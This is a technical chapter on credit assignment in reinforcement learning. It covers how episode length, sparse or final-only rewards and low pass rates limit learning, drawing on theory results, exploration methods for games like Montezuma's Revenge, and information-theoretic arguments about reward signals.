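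The number of parameters in a large network may overstate how hard it is to train with evolution strategies. Salimans and colleagues point out that feeding a model every input twice doubles its parameters without making the task harder. Their larger networks also learned slightly better than their smaller ones. On most Atari games, evolution strategies needed between three and ten times as much data to match A3C, an established policy gradient method. On simulated robots, they needed between 0.3 and 7.9 times as many steps as another policy gradient method.

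The researchers also changed the number of decisions per game of Pong by having the agent choose a new action every one, two, three or four frames. Evolution strategies learned about equally fast in all four cases. This fits the theory, although the test did not include a policy gradient method for comparison. Keeping the policy fixed doesn't help if no variant earns a reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game where rewards are rare, evolution strategies scored zero.

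### The handwritten-digit experiment

In most tasks, a longer horizon also changes the situations an agent meets and the skills it needs. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) avoided this in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* by keeping the task the same and making only the credit assignment worse. At each step, their agent saw a random handwritten digit, chose a label, and immediately received a reward of 1 for a correct label or 0 for a wrong one. No answer affected any later digit or reward.

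They then made the learning algorithm also credit each answer with later rewards, discounted by γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1), where h is an artificial horizon. At h = 1, each answer gets credit only for its own reward, which is correct. They raised h in stages to 256, so that each answer also got credit for many later rewards it had not affected.

The value function learns the average of these irrelevant rewards and subtracts it, but their variance remains. In units of the variance of a single reward, it comes to

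(h + 1/h − 2) / 4

This is zero at h = 1, about 3.5 at h = 16 and 63.5 at h = 256. The total variance of the update should therefore have a fixed part, which comes from the task itself, and a part that grows almost in proportion to h. Using twice as many samples offsets a doubling of the variance, so the number of samples needed should also rise linearly with h, starting above zero.

Hilton and colleagues counted the answers that networks of several sizes needed to reach 99% accuracy on the training digits. The counts closely followed straight lines, though less so for larger networks and short horizons. At very short horizons, the count fell as h increased, and the researchers suspected their training settings caused this. The straight-line pattern agrees with the poker illustration, where sharing a result among 100 varied hands multiplied the number of hands needed by 100.

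The experiment is limited because the agent had nothing to explore, its actions had no lasting effects, and the true rewards were never delayed. Hilton and colleagues also doubt whether, in realistic tasks, the fixed part of the training needed is small enough for the total to be proportional to the horizon.

A later paper, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws (2026)*, criticizes this and other early work for not checking how well the fitted laws predict new results, and argues that such laws don't exist for arbitrary environments. This criticism applies more to the earlier paper's general formulas for performance, model size and training data than to its digit experiment, which tested a prediction derived beforehand. But the experiment used only one artificial task, so it can't establish how horizon affects learning in general.

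### Longer episodes

Wei and colleagues measured the effect of horizon in two tasks, HalfCheetah and Pendulum, where actions do have lasting consequences. In Pendulum, the agent swings up a weighted rod and balances it. They set the horizon to 5, 25 or 200 steps. They averaged the usual reward over all the steps, rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1, and gave it to the agent only at the end.

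They then compared the updates from single episodes with a reference gradient based on about two million episodes. The method they tested subtracts the average return of a group of episodes from each episode's return and gives every action in an episode the same weight. They measured the noise scale, which is the variance of a one-episode update divided by the squared length of the average update. It is roughly the number of episodes the agent must average before the noise is no larger than the signal.

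| Task | Noise scale at 5 steps | Noise scale at 200 steps | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 13 | 533 | 41 times |
| HalfCheetah | 144 | 4,032 | 28 times |

The horizon grew 40-fold, from 5 steps to 200, and the noise scale grew roughly in proportion. With 64 episodes per update in Pendulum, the researchers' formula implies that the update's cosine similarity to the true gradient (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated) would be about 0.91 at 5 steps and about 0.33 at 200. Keeping the noise at the same level at 200 steps would take roughly 40 times as many episodes, each 40 times longer, so the agent would need over a thousand times as many actions.

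Episode length also affected which training method worked best. Wei and colleagues compared the method above with one that uses a critic, a learned value function that helps to judge individual actions. In Pendulum with 5-step episodes, the simpler method outperformed a version that relied heavily on its critic at every tested batch size. To do so, the simpler method needed at least 256 episodes per update at 25 steps, and 65,536 at 200 steps. In HalfCheetah at 200 steps, it never outperformed the critic-based version, even with 65,536 episodes per update. Longer episodes still led the agents into new situations, so credit assignment may not explain the whole difference.

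*The Horizon Gap (2026)*, a survey of language-model agents that carry out long tasks, describes feedback from the final outcome as sparser and noisier per step when tasks get longer. *Thinking vs. Doing (2025)* found mixed effects when it trained agents to use websites with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 actions. Agents with the limit of 20 learned more slowly, which the paper attributes to noisy credit assignment. But they ended up performing better on complex tasks that required exploration, and on simpler sites the limit made little difference. A higher limit also lets an agent do more, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of longer episodes on credit assignment.

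### Fewer rewards in the same task

Comparisons of frequent and sparse rewards also give mixed results. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning (2026)* trained an agent to turn a crystal to a target orientation. With frequent feedback, the agent was rewarded according to the direction and size of each turn. With sparse feedback, it lost one point per step and gained 100 for reaching the target. Over five training runs, the agent with sparse feedback learned more slowly but finished with the same performance.

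*Refined Policy Distillation (2025)* found a much larger difference in simulated robot tasks. A standard policy gradient method could learn a task well when individual actions were rewarded, yet fail completely when the only reward came at the end. With only a final reward, it failed to learn most of the six tasks.

In both comparisons, the frequent rewards signaled the final result sooner and also gave extra guidance about which actions were useful. With final rewards alone, the robot agent also faced the exploration problem, so its failures may have come more from never completing the task than from difficulty judging actions.

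## What has been proved about learning from the final result alone

To isolate how much an agent loses by seeing only the final outcome, theorists can keep the task and goal the same and hide the individual rewards. The crystal and robot experiments can't isolate this loss.

Suppose an agent makes H decisions in a row, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and wants the highest expected total. One learner gets a record of past episodes with the reward for every step. Another gets the same record, but with the step rewards replaced by one number per episode that equals their total, either exactly or on average.

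Theorists compare the two learners by sample complexity, the number of episodes a learner needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose expected total is within ε of the best possible. With H = 20 and ε = 1, for example, totals can reach 20, and the policy's expected total may be up to one point below the best.

### Coverage

A learner that works only from a record can't try anything new, so the record has to include what a good policy would do. For each state and action, theorists divide how often the good policy would reach that state and take that action by how often the pair appears in the record. The largest of these ratios is the coverage coefficient, C, so a larger C means worse coverage. If C is 2, every state-action pair appears in the record at least half as often as it would under the good policy.

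For example, a corridor might have 20 rooms with two buttons in each. Either button opens the door to the next room, but one earns more on average. If the recorded agent chose by coin toss in every room, it pressed the better button about half the time, so C is 2. But it pressed the better button in all 20 rooms only once in 1,048,576 episodes on average, so the same ratio for whole episodes is about a million.

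In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that per-step coverage is enough for a learner given only the total reward of each episode. Per-step coverage is also all that a learner given every reward needs, because it can judge each step separately. Learning from totals would seem to require coverage of whole episodes, because each total belongs to a whole episode.

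### Recovering step rewards from totals

One method starts with a set of candidate reward functions, each of which assigns a reward to every action in every state. Using half of the recorded data, the learner picks the function whose summed rewards best match the recorded totals. It then uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half and passes the result to any learning method designed for step rewards.

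Because errors can cancel, a function that is one point too high at one step and one point too low at another might match every recorded total and still give the wrong value for a policy that combines the steps differently.

The proof limits this danger with the Markov property, under which what follows a state does not depend on how the agent got there. Suppose the record contains episodes that enter a room by route A or B and leave by route C or D, in all four combinations. If the function matches all four totals, its error on A must cancel its error on C and also its error on D, so C and D have the same error, and by the same reasoning A and B do too. The errors therefore cancel whichever of these routes a new policy takes through the room. This check is weak for rooms that rarely appear in the record, but with good coverage the new policy rarely visits them either.

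Jia and colleagues show that the number of episodes needed to estimate a policy's value to within ε is at most of order

H³ · C · log(K/δ) / ε²

where K is the number of candidate functions and δ is the allowed chance of failure. Here the total reward lies between 0 and 1. The formula has no term like 2ᴴ, so hiding the step rewards adds at most a polynomial cost, one that grows like a fixed power of H. The researchers infer that any gap between the two kinds of feedback in practice probably comes from the algorithms, not from a lack of information in the totals.

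A polynomial factor can still be large, since H³ is a million when H is 100. The theorem also helps less with language models that choose one token at a time. Their state is usually all the text so far, so different texts never lead to the same state, and routes like A and B never meet. Jia and colleagues note that per-step coverage is then essentially the same as coverage of whole episodes.

### The exact rate for recorded data

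In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) prove that a learner using recorded data that shows only total rewards needs on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes in the worst case, when step rewards are between 0 and 1 and totals are at most H. They also give an algorithm that matches this bound up to the coverage coefficient and logarithmic factors, so the fourth power of H is exact.

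The algorithm, OPAC, jointly fits a reward function and a value function to the record. Among the pairs that fit well, it favours one that gives the current policy a low estimated value relative to the recorded behaviour. This pessimism stops the learner from favouring actions that look good only because the record has few examples of them. OPAC then shifts the policy towards the actions with the highest estimated values and repeats the process.

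Ren and Xie cite an earlier lower bound of order H³/ε² for learners that see every step's reward. By comparison, seeing only the total reward adds a factor of H. The true gap could be smaller where no method that sees step rewards achieves this lower bound.

Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor to compressing H rewards into one number. Their worst-case task is the corridor of buttons. The learner has nothing to explore, because both buttons appear equally often in the record, and it knows where every button leads. In each room, one button has an average reward of (1 + Δ)/2 and the other (1 − Δ)/2. The learner sees only a final score of H or 0, with the probability of H set so that the average score equals the expected total reward.

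Suppose H is 20 and Δ is 0.1. If each room gave a visible reward of 1 or 0, the better button would raise the chance of a 1 from 45% to 55%. When only the final score is visible, the better button raises the chance of a final score of 20 by half a percentage point. This effect is 20 times smaller, so detecting it takes about 400 times as many episodes.

The same reasoning gives the fourth power of H. A policy that presses the wrong button in half the rooms loses HΔ/2. To keep this loss below ε, the learner has to detect a Δ of about 2ε/H, which changes the chance of a high score by about 2ε/H². Detecting a change of size x in a probability takes on the order of 1/x² episodes, so the learner needs on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes.

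In this corridor, the gap between the two learners is H², or 400. The overall gap is smaller because the worst case for a learner with step rewards is a different, harder task.

The learner needs so many episodes partly because the final score is crude. If it saw the actual sum of the 20 visible rewards instead, luck would typically move that sum by about 2.2 points, compared with 10 points for a score of either 0 or 20. The learner would then need only 20 times as many episodes as with step rewards, in line with the poker example. If the rewards involved no luck, the learner could find every better button by solving simultaneous equations from little more than 20 varied episodes.

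### Doubling the horizon

The effect of a longer horizon depends on whether the allowed error grows with the horizon. The table leaves out constants and the coverage coefficient, so only the ratios between its entries are meaningful.

| Horizon H | Allowed error ε | Totals only, H⁴/ε² | Every step's reward, H³/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 1 | 160,000 | 8,000 |
| 20 | 2 | 40,000 | 2,000 |

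When the learner sees only the total reward, doubling the episode length H while keeping the allowed error at one point multiplies the number of episodes needed by 16. If the allowed error also doubles, so that it stays at 10% of the maximum total, the number rises fourfold. The actual number of episodes could be very different from these figures, since the constant in Ren and Xie's lower bound is about one in a million.

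Their H⁴ is not directly comparable to the H³ from Jia and colleagues, because the papers measure rewards on different scales. Dividing every reward by H puts the total between 0 and 1 and turns an error of ε into ε/H. In these units, H⁴/ε² becomes H²/ε².

The two results still cover different tasks. Jia and colleagues allow a single step to earn the entire reward of 1, while Ren and Xie's rescaled setting limits the reward at each step to 1/H.

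### Comparisons instead of totals

Sometimes the only feedback is which of two episodes a person preferred. Ren and Xie adapt OPAC to this case and obtain the same H⁴/ε² rate, multiplied by a factor that depends on how people compare episodes.

That factor can be very large. In the standard model of preferences, the chance that a person prefers one episode to another depends on the difference between their totals, multiplied by a constant γ. When one episode is much better, people almost always choose it, so their choice gives little information about how much better it is. With γ = 1, the factor in the bound is about 44,000 at H = 10 and about 970 million at H = 20. The bound is an upper limit, but it does not guarantee that comparisons are as good as totals when totals vary widely.

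### All-or-nothing goals

So far, the goal has been to maximize a sum. Now suppose each room in the corridor has one right button and one wrong one, and the agent succeeds only if it presses the right button in every room. The door opens whichever button it presses, so the agent doesn't find out about a mistake until the end.

Ren and Xie prove that any learner working from recorded coin-toss episodes may need on the order of 2ᴴ of them. With n episodes, its expected success rate falls short of the best possible by at least

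¼ · (1 − n/2ᴴ⁻¹)

for at least one arrangement of the buttons. The shortfall is therefore at least one eighth with 256 episodes at H = 10, or with 262,144 episodes at H = 20.

The learner gets little information from each failure because an episode scores 0 whether one button is wrong or ten. At H = 20, a failure rules out only one of the 1,048,576 possible combinations. If the final score counted the correct buttons, a score of 13 would leave only 77,520 combinations.

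A success reveals every right button, but successes are rare. In 1,000 episodes with buttons chosen by coin toss, the chance of at least one success is about 62% at H = 10 and about 0.1% at H = 20. With a reward for each step, a single episode would reveal every right button at either length, because a reward of 0 in a room means the other button is right.

Per-step coverage is still 2 in this task, so good coverage is not enough when one mistake cancels everything else. The agent could not avoid the problem by keeping track of whether it had already made a mistake. The final reward would then depend only on the last state and action, as the theorem of Jia and colleagues allows, but the coverage coefficient would rise from 2 to 2²⁰ because coin-toss episodes would hardly ever reach the last room without a mistake.

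Learning can be easier for other goals that are not sums of the step rewards. Ren and Xie give conditions under which the complexity of learning stays polynomial. Two of these conditions are that the learner knows the rule for combining the step rewards and that different step rewards lead to noticeably different final results.

### Learners that choose their own actions

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that collect their own episodes. Its analysis uses coverability, the best coverage coefficient that any one record could have for all the policies under consideration, instead of the coverage of a particular record. When each episode's total reward is between 0 and 1, the paper's algorithm needs on the order of H³/ε² episodes, multiplied by the coverability and a measure of the candidate functions' complexity. This is within about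 a factor of H of the known guarantee for a similar algorithm that receives the reward for every step.

A learner that sees only the final result can get stuck if it first fits a reward function and then acts as if that function were correct. Chen and colleagues give a two-step example in which only the choice between actions A and B at the second step matters.

| Reward function | Step 1 | Step 2, action A | Step 2, action B | Total with A | Total with B |
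|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Mistaken | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

If the learner has only tried B, both functions match the total of 0.39. If it picks the mistaken one, B looks better, so it keeps choosing B and never discovers the error. Seeing the reward of 0.20 at the first step would have ruled out the mistaken function.

The algorithm avoids this problem by choosing the reward function and the value estimates together, favouring combinations that fit the data and predict a high total. The true reward function predicts 0.40, so the learner tries A.

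### A two-step task with an exponential gap

Chen and colleagues also construct a task that is easy with step rewards and extremely hard with totals, even though it has only two steps. The learner chooses a direction in d-dimensional space from a long list, and one direction on the list is the target. Let x measure how closely the chosen direction matches the target. It is 1 for the target and at most 2/3 for every other direction. In one version of the task, the average rewards are:

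- Step 1: [1 + x + max(0, x − 2/3)] / 3
- Step 2: (1 − x) / 3

The reward at step 2 falls as the choice gets closer to the target, whatever the learner does at that step. A learner that sees this reward can use it to judge how close its choice was, and needs on the order of d²/ε² episodes to find a good policy.

The two x terms outside the maximum cancel in the total. The average total is 7/9 for the target and exactly 2/3 for every other direction, so it doesn't show how close a wrong guess is to the target. The learner has to test the directions one by one, and the list can contain about 1.5 to the power d/2 of them. As d rises from 20 to 100, that number grows from about 58 to about 640 million, while d² grows only from 400 to 10,000.

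Delay can't explain this gap, because the final result arrives after two steps. The task is consistent with the algorithm's guarantee. No single record can cover every possible first choice well, so coverability grows as fast as the list. The learner with step rewards doesn't need to test every direction because those rewards follow a simple pattern, which disappears when a learner sees only their sum.

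The example is designed to make the cancellation exact, so few real tasks are likely to be this extreme. But it shows that totals are not always nearly as useful as step rewards.

### From worst cases to real training

The positive theorems assume that the candidate reward functions include the true one, or at least a close approximation. Those of Ren and Xie and of Chen and colleagues also assume a set of value functions rich enough that looking one step ahead from any of them gives a function the set can closely approximate. These conditions are hard to check for a large neural network on a new task.

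The guarantees also apply only to particular algorithms. OPAC and the main algorithm of Chen and colleagues estimate a reward for each step, which the basic policy gradient does not do, so a proof that the totals contain enough information doesn't mean the policy gradient will use it well. Chen and colleagues describe the optimization in their main algorithm as computationally inefficient. For tasks in which an action taken from a given state always leads to the same next state, they give a simpler version that fits value estimates directly to the totals. The bound in its guarantee grows as H⁴/ε², with totals still between 0 and 1.

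The lower bounds apply to every algorithm, but only for the hardest tasks in a given family. The all-or-nothing result depends heavily on the recorded agent having chosen its buttons by coin toss. If it had pressed the right button 90% of the time in each room, about one episode in eight would have succeeded even at H = 20, and a single success would have revealed the whole sequence.

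## What happens when almost every attempt fails

In a task like the twenty-fork maze, where every step has to be right, the pass rate is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the 20th power. A modest difference in that chance therefore changes the pass rate by a large factor.

| Chance of getting each step right | Pass rate over 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 60% | 1 in 27,351 |
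| 70% | 1 in 1,253 |
| 80% | 1 in 87 |
| 90% | 1 in 8 |
| 96.6% | 1 in 2 |

If a task requires 20 independent steps to all succeed, raising the success rate of each step from 50% to 60% makes success on the whole task 38 times as likely. But if the agent has never completed the task, its rewards don't reflect this improvement, so it first has to solve the exploration problem.

### A chest at the bottom of the sea

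*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this problem with a task called deep sea. The agent starts in the top left corner of a grid with N rows and N columns. Each move takes it down one row and either left or right, so every episode lasts N moves. Two buttons control the direction, but the button for "right" varies from square to square, and the agent doesn't know in advance which it is. A chest in the bottom right corner is equally likely to hold treasure worth 1 point or a bomb worth −1 point. The agent reaches the chest only by going right at every move, and each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N points.

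An agent that presses buttons at random reaches the chest with probability (1/2)ᴺ. In a grid of 50 rows, that takes 2⁵⁰ episodes on average, or about 1.1 quadrillion. (The paper says over a quintillion, which is too high by a factor of nearly a thousand.)

The task is still easy for an agent that remembers where each button took it. Suppose it goes right wherever it knows how and guesses everywhere else. A wrong guess takes it off course, but it then knows which button moves right from that square. It learns at least one more square of the route in every episode, so it finds the chest within 50 episodes, and in about 25 on average.

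That strategy works only for this task, so Osband and colleagues also compare more general ones.

| How the agent explores | Expected episodes to learn the best policy |
|---|---|
| Always takes the action that looks best so far | Never learns it |
| Does the same, but with some random actions | On the order of 2ᴺ |
| Also tries actions that reveal something immediately | Never learns it |
| Assumes the chest holds treasure until it finds out | At most N |
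| Before each episode, draws one plausible set of values at random and acts on it | At most about 2N |

An agent that always takes the action that looks best stays away from the chest, because the contents are worth zero on average and getting there reduces its reward. Adding random actions is the most widely used method of exploration, but the agent then reaches the chest only by luck. An agent that seeks only immediate information stops going right once it knows what the first buttons do. The last two strategies work because they give the agent a reason to keep going right for many moves before it learns anything useful.

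In *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019) tested three learning algorithms on grids of up to 50 rows, with 10,000 episodes each. Only Bootstrapped DQN, which uses estimates of its own uncertainty to guide exploration, handled the larger grids.

Clever exploration helps only when the agent can learn from episodes without a reward. In deep sea it can, because it sees where each button takes it. The all-or-nothing corridor from the previous section gives no such clues, so any exploration strategy has to try the combinations one by one.

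### Montezuma's Revenge

Most real tasks lie between those two extremes. The best-known example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player searches a pyramid of rooms for keys and treasure. To get the first key, the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a moving skull and climb a third ladder. The player earns nothing before reaching the key. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, report that random actions produce a reward about once in half a million steps. DQN, a widely used agent that explores by mixing in random actions, scored 0 after 200 million frames, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

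Researchers then tried rewarding the agent for novelty. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) added a bonus of 0.05/√(n + 0.01), where n is the number of times the agent has seen the current screen. A new screen earns 0.5 and a screen it has seen 100 times earns 0.005, so the agent gradually has less incentive to revisit familiar places.

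Two screens are rarely identical, so nearly every true count would be zero. Bellemare and colleagues instead trained a model to estimate how probable each screen was, and measured how much this estimate rose after one more viewing. A rise from 1 in 99 to 2 in 100 is what would result if the screen had appeared once in the first 99 frames, so n is 1. Within 50 million frames, their agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

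*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) measured novelty with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The other learns to predict those numbers, training on the screens the agent has visited. Its predictions are worse for unfamiliar screens, so the agent receives the size of the error as a bonus reward.

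If the agent were instead rewarded for failing to predict the next screen, it could watch static on a television forever, because static never becomes predictable. Burda and colleagues avoid this problem because their fixed network always gives the same numbers for the same screen. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms, and it was the first to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Even when they removed the game's own rewards, the agent found more than half the rooms.

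*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) argues that earlier methods have two weaknesses. An agent can lose track of promising places it has already found, and its random exploratory actions can stop it from getting back to a distant place, especially if the route is dangerous.

The Go-Explore method keeps an archive of the places the agent has reached and the best route to each. It picks a place from the archive, returns there by loading a saved game state, and then starts taking random actions. If the agent reaches somewhere new, Go-Explore adds that place to the archive. To keep the archive small, it shrinks each screen to a coarse image and treats matching images as the same place.

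A stored route is only a list of button presses, and it fails if the game responds slightly differently. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore add a stage that uses the best routes as demonstrations to train a policy that can cope with random disturbances.

Go-Explore was also tested on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf and got a reward only for doing so. PPO, a standard policy gradient method, found no reward in a billion frames. Neither did an agent with a novelty bonus, even with added bonuses for touching the object. Go-Explore found successful routes to all four shelves in about a fiftieth as many frames, and the final policies succeeded in 99% of trials.

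### Starting close to the reward

Salimans and Chen avoided most of the search by using one recorded demonstration of Montezuma's Revenge. They first placed the agent near the end of the recording. Once at least 20% of attempts matched the demonstrator's score from that point, they moved the start slightly earlier, and they repeated this until the agent played the whole game.

The same approach works in the twenty-fork maze, where a wrong turn ends the attempt. An agent that starts at the last fork succeeds half the time. If one success is enough to learn the turn, the agent can then start at the nineteenth fork, where it again has only one new turn to learn. At each new fork it fails once on average, which takes one step, and then succeeds and walks the rest of the route. Learning all 20 turns this way takes about 230 steps on average. An agent that always starts at the entrance needs an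 average of about 2.1 million steps to reach its first success.

With 40 forks, an agent that starts close to the reward needs about 860 steps, compared with 2.2 trillion from the beginning. Starting close to the reward therefore makes the number of steps grow roughly quadratically with the number of forks instead of exponentially, and Salimans and Chen measured the same change in a similar task. Go-Explore gets much the same benefit from its saved states, but it has to find the route first.

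| Agent | Help it received | Score in Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | None | 0 |
| Bellemare and colleagues | Novelty bonus | 6,600 in the best run |
| Salimans and Chen | Demonstration and saved states | 74,500 |
| Ecoffet and colleagues | Saved states | 43,791 |
| Ecoffet and colleagues | Saved states and details such as room number, position and keys | 1,731,645 |

The average human scores 4,753, and the human record is 1.2 million. The agents' scores are not all comparable, because Ecoffet and colleagues used a harder test in which the game sometimes repeats the previous action. When Salimans and Chen tried their agent with such repeats, its average score fell to about 10,000. Both methods also depend on returning to an earlier moment, which is easy in a simulator and usually impossible elsewhere.

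### Easier problems, pre-training and equal opponents

A trainer who can't move the starting point can often provide easier problems. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a language model a graph-search task that it never solved. They tried methods that added more frequent rewards, encouraged varied answers or improved credit assignment, but none worked when the model never produced a correct answer. When they added easier examples to the training set, the model eventually learned the hard task with no change to the learning algorithm. This was one artificial task, so it doesn't show that more frequent rewards always fail. The result does fit the arithmetic of success rates, because practice on easy problems can improve individual steps, which raises the pass rate on hard problems.

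However, a few successes may not be enough. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. After several fixes the training run was stable, but only about 5% of attempts passed any test. At step 146 the average reward was no higher than at step 16, and the model had not learned to fix any new kinds of bug. In nearly every group of attempts at the same bug, every attempt failed, which leaves the usual training method with nothing to compare, as a later section explains. The book also attributes the lack of progress to the small training set of about 280 bugs and the difficulty of telling which of the roughly ten commands in an attempt had mattered.

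Pre-training raises the pass rate before reinforcement learning begins. A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, including worked solutions and code. It may then get most of the steps right even in a problem it has never seen. In the table at the start of this section, raising the accuracy of each step from 50% to 90% has the same effect as making about 127,000 times as many attempts.

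In games, self-play keeps the pass rate from falling too low. A beginner agent that would lose every game against a champion wins about half its games against a copy of itself, leaving draws aside. As the agent improves, so does its opponent. This works only when the task is a contest, and the agent may learn habits that beat its copy but no other opponent.

### The most a pass or fail can convey

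A pass rate near 50% is useful for another reason. It maximizes the information that the agent can get from each result.

Information theory measures how surprising an event is. An event with probability p conveys log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit for a coin toss and about 6.6 bits for something that happens once in a hundred times. An attempt with pass rate p succeeds with probability p and then conveys −log₂ p bits. It fails with probability 1 − p and then conveys −log₂(1 − p) bits. The average is

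H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of 1%, an agent succeeds on average once in a hundred attempts. That success conveys 6.6 bits, while each failure conveys only about 0.014 bits because failure was the likely outcome. The average is 0.081 bits per attempt, compared with 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%. Swapping the success and failure rates doesn't change the average, so an agent that succeeds 99% of the time also gets only 0.081 bits per attempt, which makes it slow to turn a good agent into a very reliable one.

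*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, relates this limit to episode length. DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason at length, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and a later version used about 23,000. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a rough figure for reasoning problems and guesses 1 million for software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half.

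| Pass rate | Most bits per attempt | Tokens per bit, 10,000-token episodes | Tokens per bit, 1,000,000-token episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 10% | 0.469 | 21,000 | 2.1 million |
| 1% | 0.081 | 124,000 | 12.4 million |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 877,000 | 87.7 million |

In pre-training, by contrast, the model learns the correct next token at every position. Ord estimates that this provides at most 16 bits per token at the start of training and about 3 bits for most of it. Three bits per token is 30,000 times the best rate in the table for the shorter episodes and 3 million times the best rate for the longer ones.

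Pre-training has an advantage even when the answer is a single token. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 1 in 100,000. If the model is shown that token, it gets 16.6 bits. If it has to guess and finds out only whether it was right, it gets 0.00018 bits on average. At a probability of 1 in 100, the figures are 6.6 and 0.081 bits, and at 1 in 2 they are both 1 bit.

A learner that sees the right token can always work out whether its own guess was correct, so on average it learns at least as much as one that is told only "right" or "wrong". The formulas seem to favour guessing when the chance of being right is above 50%, because the figure for seeing the token covers only the case where the model's favourite is right. At 90%, a guess provides 0.47 bits on average, while seeing the token provides 0.15 bits if the favourite is right and much more if it is wrong.

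A model could also spend much of its training at low pass rates. If each tenfold improvement takes about the same amount of computation, a model that starts at 1 in 100,000 spends more than half of its training getting to 1 in 100. During that time, it gets less than a tenth of a bit of information from each guess.

H(p) is an upper limit on the useful information, which can be much lower. In the poker hand with two aces, the agent wins 79.5% of the time whether it bets or checks, so a win or loss gives 0.73 bits about which card came but none about which action was better.

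### Scarce information and scarce rewards

Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that what makes credit assignment hard is scarce information, and that scarce rewards matter only when they cause it. They measure how much an agent's actions reveal about its later returns:

I(A;Z|S) = E[ D( p(Z|s,a) ‖ p(Z|s) ) ]

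Here Z is the return from state s onwards. p(Z|s) is the probability of each possible return under the current policy, and p(Z|s,a) is the probability of each return once the agent has taken action a. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how much the two distributions differ. E averages this divergence over the states and actions that the policy produces. A task is "ε-information-sparse" if the average is at most a small number ε for every policy the agent might start with.

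In the three-move maze from the first section, the coin-tossing agent's turn at the last fork decides the result, so it carries 1 bit. The choice at the pillar carries none. The first turn changes the chance of escape from 1/4 to either 1/2 or zero, so it carries 0.31 bits on average. Since the agent reaches the last fork in half of all episodes, an episode provides 0.31 + 0.5, or 0.81 bits.

This equals H(1/4), the limit for a pass rate of one in four, because only the agent's own moves affect the result. In the twenty-fork maze, the total is about 0.00002 bits per episode, and the first turn contributes roughly a millionth of a bit.

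Rewards can be frequent and still provide no information. Arumugam and colleagues give the example of adding a constant to every reward. In a 50-row deep sea grid, an extra point per move would give the agent 50 points in every episode whatever it did. It would never receive a zero reward, but it would be no closer to finding the chest. This holds only if all episodes have the same length. In a maze where a wrong turn ends the attempt, an extra point per move would reward correct turns. A bonus that depends on the distance to the goal does provide information, as a later section discusses.

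A rare reward can still be very informative. In a memory test by Osband, Doron and colleagues, the agent sees one of two signals at the start and must choose the matching action at the end, up to 100 steps later. Nothing it does in between matters, and the only reward is for the final choice. An agent that guesses is right half the time, so once it takes the signal into account, the result gives it a full bit of information about that choice.

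The test also shows that an agent can fail to learn even when the reward contains the information it needs. Agents without a memory failed whenever the test was longer than one step. An agent with a memory did well on tests of up to 30 steps. On longer tests it fell to the level of chance, although the final reward was just as informative, because its training method traced errors back only 30 steps.

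The measure can also include information that doesn't help an agent choose an action. Suppose an agent can either keep its chips or make a fair bet of one chip on a coin toss. The return reveals which option it took, so the measure is one bit, but both options have the same average return and an advantage of zero. Arumugam and colleagues describe their measure as a counterpart of the advantage for whole distributions of returns, and they leave open how learning algorithms should use it.

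The definition helps explain why pre-training matters so much, because whether a task is information-sparse depends on the policies the agent might start with. In the same twenty-fork maze with the same reward, a coin-tossing agent gets 0.00002 bits per episode, while an agent that takes each turn correctly 90% of the time gets 0.53 bits, about 26,000 times as much.

### When a few bits are enough

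If reinforcement learning provides so little information, its success with language models needs explaining. Ord suggests several reasons why his comparison may matter less than it seems. His figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less in either kind of training. Partial credit can raise the limit, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a detailed score. Information about whether an attempt succeeded is also more useful than some other information, because it is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty website comment usually isn't.

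This difference in relevance may be large enough to offset much of the difference in quantity. Suppose a pre-trained model knows 1,024 ways to approach a type of problem, and only one works reliably. Identifying that one takes 10 bits. A 10,000-token document might provide 30,000 bits, but most of them would concern vocabulary, style and facts that are irrelevant to the choice. In principle, ten attempts could identify the reliable approach, if each result ruled out half of the remaining ones.

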